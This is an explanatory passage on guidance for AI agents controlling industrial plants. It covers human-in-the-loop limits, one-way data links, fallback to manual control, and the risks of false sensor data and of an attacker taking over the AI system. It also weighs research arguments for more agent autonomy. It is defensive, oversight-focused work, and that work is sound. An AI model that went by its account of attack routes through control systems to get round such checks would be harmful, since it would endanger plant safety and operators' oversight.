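The guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, warning that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing the control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. Alternative sensors are the most useful of these against false data, because a threshold calculated from a false reading may never be crossed. The guidance lists better safety, reliability and trust as benefits of human involvement, but does not measure them.

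It also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the plant's network. It recommends one-way transfer for data going to business networks. This protects well against an attacker who takes over the AI system and tries to reach the plant through it, but it doesn't stop false readings from travelling outward. A strictly one-way link would also prevent an optimiser from sending setpoints back, so a person would have to enter them or the owner would need a separate, controlled return path.

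Owners should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the change. The guidance recommends adding AI failures to their existing safety procedures, with steps for bypassing or replacing the AI system. It also suggests negotiating contracts that let the operator disable AI features and asking whether a product can run without a constant connection to its vendor.

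The guidance is firmer on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The risk that someone could deceive the model with false data strengthens the case. The guidance accepts other uses of language models, which it describes as typically working in business systems, possibly with data exported from the plant. An agent that chooses setpoints for efficiency is hard to classify, because a wrong temperature reading can turn an energy decision into a safety decision.

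The guidance says that international technical standards for AI mostly address office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that apply to critical infrastructure. It points owners to three documents on securing AI models and their data from ETSI, a European standards body. Because standards are changing rapidly, it also tells owners to check whether the current ones suit their plant.

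### The case for more autonomy

Researchers who build these agents argue that too much human control would lose benefits. Luo and colleagues note that a cooling plant has a huge number of setpoint combinations, and that the best one changes with the weather, the building's load and the condition of the machines, so fixed rules cannot easily track it. Their agent cut energy use by 9% and 13% at the two sites without a person approving each setpoint. Cooling buildings uses about 10% of the world's electricity, so savings on this scale could matter for the climate.

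Vyas, Gill and colleagues argue that AI agents could make industrial plants safer. When a plant develops a fault, many alarms may sound at once and overwhelm the operators, whose experience varies from shift to shift. An agent that finds a sound recovery plan in under a minute could prevent damage while a person was still working out what had happened. Su and colleagues argue that wind and solar power strengthen the case for trained agents on electricity grids, because they make the grid more complicated and conventional calculations slower. But their review also finds that safe reinforcement learning is rarely used on real equipment, and then mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

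These are good arguments against approving every action by hand, but weaker ones against the other safeguards. Google's agent achieved its savings with action limits, separate safety checks and a rule-based controller ready to take over. The trials also took place without any known attack, so they show the savings from autonomy but not the harm that could result if someone falsified the readings.

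Margins are harder to reconcile with the savings. Suppose that tolerating false readings raised energy use at Google's sites by the same percentages as in the machine hall. With a tolerance of 0.5 °C, the site that saved 9% would still use about 3% less energy than under the rule-based controller. With a tolerance of 3 °C, it would use about 25% more, and the owner would do better to switch the agent off. The hall's figures are invented, but an owner who wants both autonomy and protection has a reason to spend money on better sensors and checks, which reduce the error the agent has to tolerate.
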